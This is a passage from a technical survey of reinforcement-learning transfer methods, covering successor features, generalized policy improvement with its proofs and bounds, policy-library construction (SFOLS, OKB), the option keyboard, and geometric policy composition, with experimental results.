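Here ρ is the distribution of states in the data. To make this practical, forward-backward representations approximate m as the dot product of two learned lists of numbers, F(s,a,z) and B(s⁺). Only B depends on s⁺, so

$$Q_r(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)\cdot \mathbb{E}_{s^+ \sim \rho}\left[B(s^+)\, r(s^+)\right] = F(s,a,z)\cdot z_r$$

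The agent trains on randomly chosen values of z, without rewards from the tasks it will face later. Given a new reward, it computes z_r from a sample of states and their rewards, sets z = z_r, and takes the action with the highest value. In principle this covers every reward function, so the agent has predictions even about states that no one specified as features, but vectors of limited length cannot represent every policy's state visits exactly.

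Di Ventura and colleagues divide the errors of such methods into three parts. Reward error arises when the method cannot express the task's reward, inference error when it cannot extract the best policy exactly, and approximation error when its learned predictions are inaccurate. They measured all three in a four-room grid with 104 states, small enough to compute the true values:

| Method | Reward error | Inference error | Approximation error |
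|---|---|---|---|
| Successor features with a fixed policy library | Disappears with enough features | Grows with more features | Smallest |
| Universal successor features | Disappears with enough features | None | Larger |
| Forward-backward representation | None | Shrinks with longer lists | Larger |

Total error was similar for all three methods. With more features, a fixed library has to cover a larger range of possible tasks, so its inference error grows.

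Some newer methods change what the agent learns. TD-JEPA (2026) trains the features and their successor features together, so that the features suit the predictions the agent will build on them. One-step FB (2026) learns the successor measure of only the policy that collected the data, and improves on that policy once for each new reward. Di Ventura and colleagues note that one-step FB has performed well, although nothing guarantees that the resulting policy is optimal.

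Most of these methods work best when the agent receives a compact description of the state. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that performance drops sharply when the agent learns from images instead. In a task where a simulated walker has to stand, an image-based agent's reward estimates still rose with the return it achieved, but its value estimates followed the return only weakly. The features were adequate, so the weak point was the successor features. Training the image-processing network together with ψ had made the network focus on parts of the image largely unrelated to the movement.

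They therefore trained that network separately, to predict the next state and identify the action taken, and gave the agent a more flexible policy network. Averaged over four reward-free datasets with four runs on each, the zero-shot score rose from the best earlier method's 401 to 453 on the walker tasks, from 266 to 355 with a four-legged robot, and from 454 to 543 with a simulated cheetah. With a robot arm, it rose only from 40 to 41. On one of the datasets, the starting method scored 231 on the walker tasks. The new policy network alone raised this to 345, the separately trained image network alone to 396, and both together to 439.

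## Generalized policy improvement: acting on the best of several policies

When an agent has several policies in its library, generalized policy improvement (GPI) takes the action with the highest value under any of them:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

The agent compares all the values again in each new state and may act on a different policy's value. With only one policy in the library, GPI is the ordinary greedy step from the policy improvement theorem.

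GPI requires only action values. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) notes that GPI's guarantee does not depend on successor features, which only reduce the computation needed to obtain those values.

### Why the result is never worse than the library

Barreto and colleagues proved that the GPI policy is at least as good as every policy in the library, from every state. Their proof uses the Bellman operator $T^\pi$. It takes any table of action values Q and replaces each entry with the reward for the step plus the discounted entry for what π does next:

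$$(T^\pi Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, Q(s',\pi(s'))$$

The operator is monotone, so raising entries of $Q$ never lowers an entry of $T^\pi Q$. If we apply it repeatedly to any starting table, the result converges to the true values $Q^\pi$.

Let $Q_{\max}(s,a)$ be the largest value of action a in state s under any library policy, and let π be the GPI policy. Since π always takes the action with the largest $Q_{\max}$, the following holds for every library policy $\pi_i$:

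$$\begin{aligned}
(T^\pi Q_{\max})(s,a) &= r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_b Q_{\max}(s',b) \\
&\ge r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, Q^{\pi_i}(s',\pi_i(s')) \\
&= Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)
\end{aligned}$$

The inequality holds because a maximum over all actions and policies is at least as large as any single value in it. The last line is the Bellman equation for $\pi_i$. Because this is true for every i, $T^\pi Q_{\max}$ is at least $Q_{\max}$ in every entry. Monotonicity preserves the inequality each time one applies the operator again:

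$$Q_{\max} \le T^\pi Q_{\max} \le (T^\pi)^2 Q_{\max} \le \dots \to Q^\pi$$

So $Q^\pi$ is at least $Q_{\max}$, which completes the proof. $Q_{\max}$ is the value of taking an action and then following the best single policy from there. Each application of the operator lets the agent compare its policies once more before it settles on one, and an extra comparison never lowers the value.

If the agent has only estimates, each within ε of the true value, one application of the operator can lower the estimated maximum by up to (1 + γ)ε. Discounting limits the total over all applications to (1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ), and the gap between the estimated and the true maximum adds another ε. Together these come to 2ε/(1 − γ):

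$$Q^\pi(s,a) \ge \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a) - \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

This is the same penalty as for a single policy, and it doesn't grow with the size of the library. But ε is the largest error in the library, and a single overestimated value can determine the action. Barreto and colleagues' agent kept training the policy whose predictions had just determined its action, so that such errors would not last.

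*Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026) states two further assumptions of the theorem, that the dynamics stay fixed and that there is only one decision-maker. The guarantee can therefore fail in a team.

Within a single task, GPI soon reduces to ordinary policy improvement, because once the GPI policy is in the library, it is at least as good as every other policy in every state. When the task changes, however, one old policy may be best in some states and another in the rest. The GPI policy then does better than each of them in at least one state.

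### An action that neither policy would choose

Suppose the features are coffee and food, and the agent is in a state with three actions. It learned policy 1 on the task w = (1, 0), which rewards only coffee, and policy 2 on w = (0, 1), which rewards only food. The new task rewards both equally, with w = (0.5, 0.5).

| First action | ψ under policy 1 | ψ under policy 2 | New value under policy 1 | New value under policy 2 |
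|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0.9, 0) | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| b | (0.2, 0.3) | (0, 0.9) | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| c | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Policy 1 picks a, which is expected to yield the most coffee, and policy 2 picks b, which is expected to yield the most food. Following either policy on the new task is worth 0.45. GPI picks c, which neither policy would choose but which is worth 0.60 under policy 1.

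Acting greedily on policy 1's values alone would also lead to c. Policy 2 matters when the weights are less even. For w = (0.1, 0.9), the best action under policy 1 is still c, worth 0.60, but b is worth 0.81 under policy 2, so GPI picks b. Over all non-negative weights that add up to 1, the two policies give three different behaviours in this state: GPI picks a if coffee's weight is above 2/3, b if it is below 1/3, and c in between.

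An agent that could only hand control to one of its policies would have to take a or b, but GPI can also choose c. *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates* (Alver and Precup, 2021) points out that GPI can therefore reach many more behaviours than an agent that runs its policies one after another. However, GPI needs accurate predictions for c, and since neither policy takes c, the agent must have tried it while exploring.

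As with a single policy, GPI favors fetching an unrewarded key only if some policy in the library would then use it for something the task rewards.

### How far the result can be from the best policy

Matching the best policy in the library means little if the whole library is poor. Barreto and colleagues therefore also bounded the gap between the GPI policy and the best possible policy for the new task. Suppose each library policy is optimal for its own training task $w_i$, no feature vector is longer than $\phi_{\max}$, and all value estimates are within ε. Then

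$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a) \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max}\, \min_i \lVert w - w_i \rVert + \varepsilon\right)$$

The proof compares the new task with the nearest training task. Their rewards differ by at most $\delta = \phi_{\max}\lVert w - w_i\rVert$ per step. Over the discounted future, this changes the value of any fixed policy, and the optimal value, by at most δ/(1 − γ). The policy learned on the training task is optimal there. On the new task, the optimal value may be higher by δ/(1 − γ) and the old policy's value lower by the same amount, so the old policy falls short of optimal by at most 2δ/(1 − γ). GPI does at least as well as the old policy, apart from the penalty for estimation error.

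The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.9, $\phi_{\max}$ = 1 and weights of length 1, returns are at most 10. If the nearest training task is only 0.1 away and there is no estimation error, the bound still allows a loss of 2/(1 − 0.9) × 0.1 = 2, a fifth of the highest possible return. At a distance of 0.5, the allowed loss is 10, which guarantees nothing if rewards are never negative. Changing γ doesn't help, because the allowed loss and the highest return both scale with 1/(1 − γ).

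In the three-action example, the new task is about 0.71 away from each training task. With the same γ and $\phi_{\max}$, the bound would allow a loss of about 14, although no value in the table is above 0.9.

Much of the bound's looseness comes from its proof, which treats GPI as no better than the nearest library policy and so leaves out any gain from combining policies. The bound is more useful as a guide to which policies to keep. Barreto and colleagues suggest storing a new policy only if its task weights are far enough from those of every policy in the library, and replacing the nearest one when memory is full.

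*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) extends the bound to rewards that the features cannot express, by adding the largest error of the fitted reward inside the bracket. For the task that rewards only blue boxes, the closest fit gives "blue" and "box" a weight of 1/3 each, which is off by 1/3 for blue boxes, other blue objects and other boxes. With γ = 0.9, the bound allows a loss of about 6.7 from this error alone. Still, the result shows that performance degrades gradually as rewards move away from what the features can express. *Successor Features for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games* (2025) extends GPI and a similar bound to games in which two players take turns.

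### What a library needs for the best policy

GPI can fall short of the best policy because each value it compares is the expected return from following a single library policy after the current step, which leaves out any gain from switching policies later. It can also fall short because no policy in the library behaves usefully. Barreto and colleagues illustrate this with training tasks that each penalise one type of object instead of rewarding it. Weighted sums of those rewards can still express every task, but the best policy on each training task is to stand still, so the library is of little use to an agent that has to collect something. The training tasks must therefore produce useful behaviour as well as cover the possible rewards.

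If the library contains an optimal policy for the new task, GPI is optimal too, because it is never worse than any policy in the library. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, use this to define a complete library. They average each policy's successor features over the possible starting states, which gives one vector per policy. A policy's average value on task w is then the dot product of its vector with w. A complete library is a convex coverage set, meaning that for every w it contains a policy with the highest attainable average value. GPI over such a set is optimal on every task that the features can express.

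Where states and actions are finite, many weights w share the same best policy, so guaranteeing optimal behaviour does not require a separate policy for each of the infinitely many w. Alver and Precup had thought that in general it would.

With a complete set, an agent could also pick the best single policy at the start and follow it throughout. GPI's practical benefit is that it can work with fewer policies. Alegre and colleagues also assume that the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, on the grounds that rescaling rewards does not change the best policy. But rescaling cannot make a negative weight positive, so "avoid food" needs an extra feature that counts food negatively.

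Their algorithm, SFOLS, builds the set one policy at a time:

1. Train a policy on each task that rewards a single feature.
2. Find the corner weights, where the best policy in the library changes from one to another.
3. For each corner, calculate the highest value that any policy could still have there, given the optimal values already known on the training tasks.
4. Train the next policy at the corner with the largest possible gain, and repeat until no corner offers any.

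Cheng proved in 1988 that the largest gap between the best attainable value and the best value in the library always occurs at a corner, so checking only the corners is enough.

In the three-action example, the library starts with policies 1 and 2, whose vectors are (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9). They tie at w = (0.5, 0.5), where each is worth 0.45. No policy can collect more than 0.9 of either feature, so the value there is at most 0.9, a possible gain of 0.45. Suppose that training at this corner produces a policy with the vector (0.6, 0.6). The new corners are where coffee's weight is 1/3 and 2/3. At both, the library is worth 0.60 and the highest value still possible is 0.70. If training there finds nothing better than 0.60, the set is complete with three policies. GPI had already found action c using only the first two policies.

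GPI also reduced the training needed in *Deep Sea Treasure*, a standard test in which a submarine on a 10 × 11 grid trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. The complete set has ten policies, one per treasure. With GPI, the agent behaved optimally for every weighting after SFOLS had trained three policies, whereas this took until the 13th round of training without GPI.

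Alegre and colleagues also tested SFOLS with neural networks on a simulated robot arm with four targets. It solved the problem with five policies, and other ways of choosing training tasks had not matched it after about three times as many rounds. Until SFOLS learned the fifth policy, GPI did considerably better than picking the best single policy. SFOLS has a scaling problem because the number of corner weights can grow exponentially with the number of features.

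### One policy per feature

Alver and Precup's library needs only one policy per feature. The agent learns each policy on a task that gives one feature a positive weight and the others negative weights. If the features are coffee and food, one policy collects coffee while avoiding food, and the other does the reverse.

This works because each policy then collects only its own feature. Policy i's successor features are zero for everything else, at least for the actions that the policy itself takes, so its value on a new task reduces to $w_i\psi_i$. GPI pursues the features with positive weights and avoids those with negative weights. Alver and Precup proved that the agent obtains the highest possible total reward on every task, under three assumptions:

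- **Transitions are deterministic.** Otherwise the agent might slip onto an item that it was trying to avoid.
- **The features are independent.** From every starting state, the agent can collect everything that counts towards one feature without triggering any other.
- **Rewards are not discounted.** The guarantee covers how much the agent collects but not how quickly.

They tested the library in the 10 × 10 coffee-and-food grid, but with five coloured items of two types. The 17 test tasks ranged from collecting the first type while avoiding the second, through collecting both, to collecting the second while avoiding the first. The independent policies did well on all of them, and adding as many as three more policies made no difference. The more obvious library, in which each policy seeks one type and ignores the other, failed on tasks where the agent had to avoid one type. This is probably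 because such a policy picks up unwanted items on its way. Its successor features then predict penalties that an agent avoiding those items would not incur, which makes good routes appear bad.

The independent policies kept their advantage when moves went wrong 12.5% or 25% of the time, so the method tolerates some randomness, although the proof does not cover it. Discounting seems to matter more. When Alegre and colleagues measured discounted return in a four-room grid with three types of object, the independent policies did poorly, which the researchers attribute to the lack of a guarantee on speed. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) uses a different method to find small libraries, in which a meta-policy chooses the weights.

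### The transfer experiments of 2017 and 2018

In the several years since the experiments that established GPI, many agents have replaced the finite library with universal successor features, which *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) calls one of the most popular frameworks for zero-shot reinforcement learning. Some work still uses GPI over a library. Shrirao and colleagues, for example, use it as their main transfer mechanism. The early experiments remain useful because they separate GPI's contribution from that of successor features.

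In a navigation experiment published by Barreto and colleagues in 2017, an agent moved through four rooms towards a goal in the farthest one. On the way it could pick up 12 objects of three types. A new task began every 20,000 steps, when the reward for each type changed to a random number between −1 and 1. On each of the 250 tasks, the agent learned a new policy, added it to its library, and used GPI over the whole library to act. Because it was still learning on each task, it was not acting zero-shot.

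Over 30 runs, the agent with successor features and GPI had an average return more than twice that of an agent that sometimes let an old policy choose its actions. That second agent did about twice as well as one that learned every task from scratch. When Barreto and colleagues turned GPI off but kept successor features, the agent started ahead of the policy-reusing agent but ended up at the same level, so the lasting advantage came from GPI.

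The method also worked with inexact features. One agent learned its features from data on the first 20 tasks and reached good performance sooner than an agent with perfect features. Noise in the features and extra features for worthless objects lowered performance only gradually.

The other experiment used a simulated two-joint robot arm, 12 target positions and neural networks. The agent trained on only four of the targets, for 200,000 steps each, and quickly became near-optimal on each one. As it practised on one target, it also improved on all the others, including the eight it never trained on. The 12 features made this easier because each measured how close the arm was to one of the 12 targets. The agent was therefore learning predictions about the eight test targets throughout training, although it never received reward for reaching them.

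The 2018 experiment made the navigation problem much harder. The agent saw a three-dimensional room only through 84 × 84 first-person images. The room held five each of televisions, balls, hats and balloons, and whenever the agent picked one up, another of the same type appeared somewhere else. Each episode lasted a minute. The agent trained on four tasks, each rewarding one type of object, before facing nine new tasks with positive rewards, negative rewards or a mixture.

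Learning features and successor features at the same time had proved unstable because each depends on the other, so Barreto and colleagues instead used the rewards of the four training tasks as the features. A policy's successor features are then its ordinary action values on each of those tasks, which the agent can learn from the actual rewards.

On a new task, the agent only had to estimate four weights from the rewards it received. It behaved well almost immediately, in an environment where learning a task normally takes hundreds of millions of steps. Its training tasks had only positive rewards, but it also did well on tasks with negative rewards, in some cases much better than agents that learned the new task directly. On other tasks, those agents eventually matched or overtook it.

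Another version also learned a policy for the new task and let GPI choose between this policy and the old ones. It outperformed the other methods on almost all tasks. GPI soon stopped using the new policy when all rewards were positive and kept alternating between the old ones, which were already good enough. When some rewards were negative, GPI gradually switched to the new policy, and the agent eventually performed better than it had with the old policies alone.

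## The option keyboard: mixing goals and switching between mixtures

An agent that uses GPI on a new task keeps the same task weights throughout, but some tasks need weights that change. For example, someone who has just had three coffees may want food rather than more coffee. The option keyboard handles such tasks with a meta-policy that picks a mixture of goals. GPI turns each mixture into behaviour without further learning, and when that behaviour stops, the meta-policy picks the next mixture.

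*The Option Keyboard* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2021) builds on Richard Sutton's analogy between an agent's actions and the keys of a piano. An ordinary agent plays one key at a time, and each note lasts one step. Options allow longer notes, and mixtures of options are chords. GPI with fixed weights is like holding one chord indefinitely.

The option keyboard combines skills by mixing their goals rather than their movements. Suppose a robot can grasp a cup by the handle or by the rim. If it averages the two movements, its hand may close on the air between the handle and the rim. Adding the two goals avoids this, because both involve holding the cup.

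### Describing an option by a cumulant

To mix options through their goals, the agent needs a cumulant for each option that determines everything the option does. The option's internal policy is easy to capture with a cumulant that is 0 for the action the policy would take and −1 for any other action, because the agent can then avoid a loss only by following the policy.

The cumulant also has to determine when the option stops. Barreto and colleagues add an artificial action, τ, that ends the option, and let the cumulant give a bonus for taking it. They call the result an extended cumulant, e. The option stops as soon as the bonus exceeds what the agent could still collect by continuing:

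$$e(h,\tau) > \max_{a \ne \tau} Q_e(h,a)$$

Here h is the history since the option began, so an extended cumulant can also encode a rule such as "stop after eight steps". The option may start in exactly those states where it would not stop immediately.

For example, an option for reaching a doorway could give a bonus of 1 for stopping there and 0 for everything else. With γ = 0.9, an agent three steps away expects 0.9³ = 0.729 from continuing and 0 from stopping, so it continues. In the doorway, stopping is worth 1 and any further step delays the bonus, so the agent stops.

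Barreto and colleagues proved that every option with a deterministic stopping rule has an extended cumulant that describes it. The result does not cover options that stop at random, for example with a fixed probability at each step.

### From mixing weights to behaviour

A mixture is a weighted sum of extended cumulants, $e = \sum_i w_i e_i$. The sum includes the stopping bonuses, so the mixed option inherits its stopping rule from the options in the mixture. Learning the best behaviour for every possible mixture would take far too long. Instead, the agent learns in advance how much of each cumulant it would collect under each option, which takes d² value functions for d options. It can then price every option under any mixture and apply GPI:

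$$\tilde{o}_e(h) \in \arg\max_{a} \max_j \sum_i w_i\, Q^{o_j}_{e_i}(h,a)$$

The action a can also be τ. By the GPI theorem, the resulting option collects at least as much of the mixed cumulant as any of the original options would, though not necessarily as much as possible.

On a task, the agent repeats three steps:

1. The meta-policy chooses weights w for the current state.
2. GPI chooses actions for that mixture until τ has the highest value.
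3. The meta-policy receives the discounted task reward collected in the meantime, learns from it, and chooses again.

The meta-policy's actions are the weights, so almost any reinforcement-learning algorithm can train it. Unlike GPI with fixed weights, it doesn't require the task's reward to be a weighted sum of the cumulants, because it learns directly from that reward.

Weights can be negative. If e₁ rewards walking and e₂ rewards grasping an object, e₁ + e₂ favours doing both, while e₁ − e₂ favours walking without grasping anything. A meta-policy that could only choose between the two original options could not specify the second behaviour.

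Alternating between the original options cannot always reproduce a mixture, because GPI may select an action that none of those options would take in that state. Even where alternating would work, the meta-policy would have to end one option and choose another at every switch. With a mixture, GPI makes those switches automatically, so the meta-policy has fewer decisions to learn.

A mixture with positive weights lies somewhere between "and" and "or", and it cannot express some useful combinations. One example is "only blue boxes", because a blue ball would still earn some reward.

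### Foraging with two options

Barreto and colleagues tested the keyboard in a 12 × 12 grid world where an agent manages two nutrients. One food contains a unit of the first nutrient, another a unit of the second, and a third a unit of each. The agent's store of each nutrient falls by 0.05 per step, so one unit lasts 20 steps. The reward for eating depends on how desirable each nutrient is at that moment, and this desirability can change with how much of the nutrient the agent already has.

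The keyboard has two options, each trained to seek one nutrient and stop after eating. The meta-policy can give each nutrient a weight of −1, 0 or 1, which makes eight mixtures, excluding the one where both weights are 0. With ten nutrients there would be 59,048 mixtures, but the keyboard would need only ten trained options and 100 value functions.

The researchers compared this agent with one that could use only the two original options and with an ordinary learner without options. They ran each ten times. They trained the keyboard once and reused it while varying how desirable the nutrients were.

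When both nutrients were always desirable, the original options were enough, and agents using them learned much faster than the ordinary learner. The options worked less well when the first nutrient was desirable and the second was not, because the option that seeks the first nutrient picks up food containing both as readily as food containing only the first, and doesn't avoid the second nutrient on the way. The researchers tried adding four mixtures, one at a time, and only (1, −1), which seeks the first nutrient and avoids the second, improved performance.

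Mixing helped most clearly in a scenario where each nutrient became undesirable above a certain level. Both original options end in a meal, so an agent restricted to them kept eating, spent most of its 300 steps with too much of both nutrients, and did very poorly. Adding any one mixture with a negative weight improved its performance considerably, but adding (1, 1) did not help. The improved agents still only matched the ordinary learner.

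### Walking in directions the robot never practised

The other experiment used a simulated four-legged robot in a square arena. The robot's only reward was 1 for reaching a target, which then moved elsewhere. It controlled eight joints and learned three options, for walking at 0°, 120° and 240°. Each option's cumulant was the robot's velocity in the intended direction for eight steps, followed by a penalty for not stopping.

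These cumulants can be added like arrows. If v is the robot's velocity, then adding the cumulants for 0° and 120° gives

$$v \cdot (1,\, 0) + v \cdot \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right) = v \cdot \left(\tfrac{1}{2},\, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

which is the velocity at 60°. If the robot alternated between the two options, it would zigzag, and since each leg is 60° off course, it would cover only half as much ground towards the target as a robot walking straight at the same speed. The mixture rewards walking straight at 60°, although the robot never trained to do so.

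To see whether the robot used this ability, Barreto and colleagues sampled 100,000 directions and checked whether the selected actions matched those of the trained options. Near the three trained directions, the robot mostly acted as the corresponding option would. Between them, it increasingly chose actions that matched none of the three options.

Learning to control the joints directly was difficult, because the robot had to reach a target by luck before it received any reward. Learning was clearly faster with the three original options, even counting the time spent training them, and mixtures brought another large improvement. Meta-policies could choose from four, six or eight directions, and those with more directions learned more slowly but performed better in the end. In the same arena, combining the options with GPI also worked better than adding their values.

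A mixed option that drifts slightly off course does little harm, because the meta-policy can correct the error with its next choice. An agent that uses GPI with fixed weights cannot make this correction. For an option keyboard, a wide range of behaviours may therefore matter more than executing each mixture perfectly.

### Choosing the policies for a keyboard

Barreto and colleagues designed their cumulants by hand for each environment. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* presents an algorithm, Option Keyboard Basis (OKB), for choosing which policies to train. The goal is a library of policies that lets the keyboard behave optimally on every task the features can express.

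A convex coverage set would also suffice, but its number of policies often grows exponentially with the number of features. A keyboard may need fewer policies because it can reproduce a missing one by using different weights in different states.

OKB uses a simpler keyboard without a stopping action. At every step, its meta-policy ω receives the state and the task weights w, and outputs mixing weights z:

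$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a) \cdot z, \qquad z = \omega(s,w)$$

If z always equals w, this is ordinary GPI. The algorithm builds the library as follows:

1. Train one policy, for example on the task that weights all features equally.
2. Train the meta-policy on the corner weights of the behaviours found so far, until no new corners appear.
3. Check at each corner whether the keyboard can express the best policy for that task.
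4. If it fails at any corner, train a policy for one of those tasks, remove redundant policies, and go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

The agent can do the check in step 3 without knowing the best policy. It compares the meta-policy's return with the return from taking some other action once and then following the meta-policy again. If another action is better, the library must be missing something needed to produce it, because a fully trained meta-policy would already have chosen any mixing weights that could.

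The main theorem states that OKB needs no more policies than a convex coverage set and that the resulting keyboard is optimal on every task whose reward is a weighted sum of the features. The two sets of policies are the same size only if no task's best policy can be assembled from policies for other tasks, as in an environment of separate corridors where different tasks require different corridors.

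The theorem assumes that training always finds an optimal policy for each new library task. It also assumes that training the meta-policy finds the best mixing weights whenever the library allows optimal behaviour. Otherwise, the check can fail because the meta-policy needs more training, and the algorithm then adds a policy that the keyboard didn't need. A sufficient library also doesn't help if the meta-policy never learns to use it. In the experiments, the agents used neural networks, estimated the check from stored experience, and repeated step 2 only five times, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to them.

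One advantage of a meta-policy over GPI with fixed weights is that it can compensate for errors in the successor features. GPI with fixed weights takes the action with the highest predicted value, even when the prediction is wrong. A meta-policy learns from the rewards that follow, so it can choose weights that lead to the right action, provided such weights exist.

### Tasks beyond weighted sums

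The same library also solves a task whose reward is not a weighted sum of the features if, in every state, the best action is also the best action for some task whose reward is such a sum. This second task can differ from state to state, and the meta-policy switches between tasks accordingly.

This does not cover every task. Suppose an agent chooses once between four outcomes, which yield (3, 0), (0, 3), (0, 0) or (1, 1) units of coffee and food, and the task rewards only (1, 1). Since (1, 1) is the average of the other three outcomes, its value under any mixing weights is the average of their values. So unless both weights are zero, at least one of the other outcomes has a higher value. No keyboard with these two features can choose (1, 1), whichever policies are in its library. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* proves the general point with a similar counterexample.

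### How Option Keyboard Basis performed

OKB's main baseline was SFOLS, which builds a convex coverage set and acts with GPI. Both methods had the same number of environment steps per round, but OKB used half of them for its meta-policy and only half for its library policies. Each result is an average over 15 runs.

*Minecart* has three features, two for delivered ores and one for fuel use. OKB was close to optimal across the test tasks with only two or three policies. *Highway*, a driving simulation, also has three features, for speed, driving in the rightmost lane and avoiding lane changes. OKB outperformed SFOLS there too. It also outperformed a version of itself that picked new training tasks at random. That version had done well in *Minecart*, so choosing training tasks carefully matters more in some environments than in others.

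In one *Highway* task, the meta-policy changed its weights substantially only twice while the agent's actions changed constantly, which suggests why a meta-policy can be easier to learn than an ordinary policy. For the first ten steps, while other cars occupied the rightmost lane, the weights stayed almost constant as the agent turned, accelerated and idled. The agent then moved right using a different library policy, and ten steps later it returned to the original one to accelerate.

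In *FetchPickAndPlace*, a simulated robot arm must move a block to a location on a table. Each feature measures how close the block is to one possible location, and the experiments used two, four, six and eight locations. As the number of features grew, OKB's lead over SFOLS widened, as one would expect if the convex coverage set becomes harder to complete. Its lead over the version trained on random tasks shrank, because more features give the meta-policy more ways to express an action.

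*Item Collection* tested a reward that is not a weighted sum. The agent had to collect every item of one type on a 10 × 10 grid before any of the other. OKB and Alver and Precup's library of one policy per feature, combined with a meta-policy, both solved the task, but OKB solved it sooner. An agent learning from scratch failed. Since both libraries succeeded, the larger benefit here probably comes from having a meta-policy, and the choice of library mainly affects how quickly it learns.

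### Weights that differ from the task's own

The keyboard's mixing weights z do not have to match the task weights w. In OKB, the task weights are non-negative and add up to 1, whereas z can be any unit vector, including one with negative entries. The meta-policy can therefore put weight on a feature that the task weights at zero.

Suppose a task rewards only coffee, and most of the coffee is in a locked room. The library holds one policy that never opens the door but sometimes picks up keys. Its successor features for two actions are:

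| First action | Coffee | Keys | Value with w = (1, 0) | Value with z = (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the key | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Towards a nearby cup | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

With the task's own weights, GPI takes the agent to the nearby cup. A meta-policy can learn from later coffee rewards to output z until the agent has the key, then switch to weights that take it to the coffee. The task still gives no reward for keys, but z makes the key part of GPI's goal. This bears on whether composition leads agents to seek unrewarded subgoals.

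The meta-policy learns from experience which mixture of goals to follow in each state. The original option keyboard trains a meta-policy on each new task. The Option Keyboard Basis (OKB) trains one in advance on many tasks whose rewards are weighted sums of the same features, so it can handle new weights without further training. It needs further training when the reward is not such a sum, as in *Item Collection*.

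### Keyboards with learned features

People chose the features in all these experiments. In *Combining Behaviors with the Successor Features Keyboard* (Carvalho, Saraiva and colleagues, 2023), an agent learned the features and task weights itself in Playroom, a three-dimensional environment it sees through first-person images. It trained on 8 tasks that required finding an object and 24 that required placing one object near another.

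For each successor feature, their network predicts probabilities over a range of values rather than a single number, which works better with learned features whose scale changes during training. Two earlier networks that predict single numbers, including the modular one from *Composing Task Knowledge with Modular Successor Feature Approximators*, did not learn the placement tasks within the same training budget.

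For a new task, the meta-policy chooses at every step which training tasks to include and adds up their learned weights. This keeps the mixture close to goals the agent has practised, but the meta-policy cannot subtract a training task to avoid something. It learned more slowly when it could choose any weights, probably because the learned weights of the training tasks lay close together and most other combinations meant little to the agent.

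The new tasks combined several placements and gave a reward only once all of them were complete. On tasks with three placements, the agent performed about as well as two standard transfer methods with over 100 million fewer frames of experience. Without practising shorter tasks first, it needed over 200 million fewer frames than one of those methods, while the other failed. No method did well on tasks with four placements and eight objects. On the shorter tasks, the keyboard learned faster, but all the methods reached similar performance after 500 million frames.

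In *The Laplacian Keyboard*, Chandrasekar and Machado (2026) learn features from data without rewards. These are the slowly varying patterns behind eigenoptions, and one network learns policies for all combinations of them. The meta-policy picks new weights every five steps. They tested the method on simulated cheetahs, walkers and four-legged robots, with 30 runs per setting.

With only one feature, the library consists of two options, one for increasing the feature and one for decreasing it. On one of the datasets, switching between them still raised the agent's zero-shot return by 378% to 3,237% on the four walker tasks, though these percentages are large partly because the zero-shot return was poor. With 50 features, the average improvement was 72% for the walker, 26% for the four-legged robot and zero for the cheetah.

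On one cheetah task, the return fell by 20%, although the meta-policy could have matched the zero-shot agent by always choosing that agent's weights. Chandrasekar and Machado attribute the drop to exploration, since 200,000 training steps were not always enough to find those weights. They also expect that better stopping rules than a fixed five steps would improve the options.

Finally, Chandrasekar and Machado compared their keyboard with OKB on a grid where the agent had to collect items in a fixed order. The version that directly ran the network's policy for the chosen weights came close to OKB's performance without hand-designed features. Another version, which applied GPI to a fixed library of policies, fell further behind as the number of features grew. They attribute this to errors compounding between evaluating the policies and choosing among them.

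## Planning over sequences of policies

A meta-policy has to learn from rewards when to change its weights. An agent that can predict where each of its policies leads can instead plan a sequence of them for a new task, without training on it.

GPI alone cannot plan over sequences of policies, because its action values don't account for switching to another policy later. Suppose a library contains "always right" and "always up", and the goal is two cells to the right and three cells up. Neither policy reaches the goal, even after a different first action. GPI therefore gives every action a value of 0, which provides no basis for choosing a direction.

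### Switching at random times

*Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition* (Thakoor, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) extends GPI to compare sequences of policies as well as single policies. A geometric switching policy starts with policy 1 and switches to policy 2 with a fixed probability α at each step. It switches to policy 3 in the same way and follows the last policy for the rest of the task. Each policy before the last runs for 1/α steps on average.

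In the example, let α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and the reward for reaching the goal be 1. The sequence "right, then up" succeeds only if the switch comes after exactly two steps, which has a probability of 0.25. Going right is therefore worth 0.25 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.16. Going up once before continuing with the same sequence succeeds only if the switch comes after exactly three steps, and is worth about 0.08, so the agent goes right. When it compares again in the next cell, one more step right followed by "always up" is certain to reach the goal. The agent gets there in five steps every time because it uses the random switching only to calculate values, not to choose when to switch.

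### Estimating the value of a sequence

Random switching lets the agent evaluate a sequence of policies using separate predictions for each one. The discount factor γ can be treated as the probability of continuing, so that the task stops with probability 1 − γ at each step. A policy's value is then the expected reward in the state where the task stops, multiplied by the average duration, 1/(1 − γ). A jumpy world model, or geometric horizon model, is a generative version of the successor measure that samples this state.

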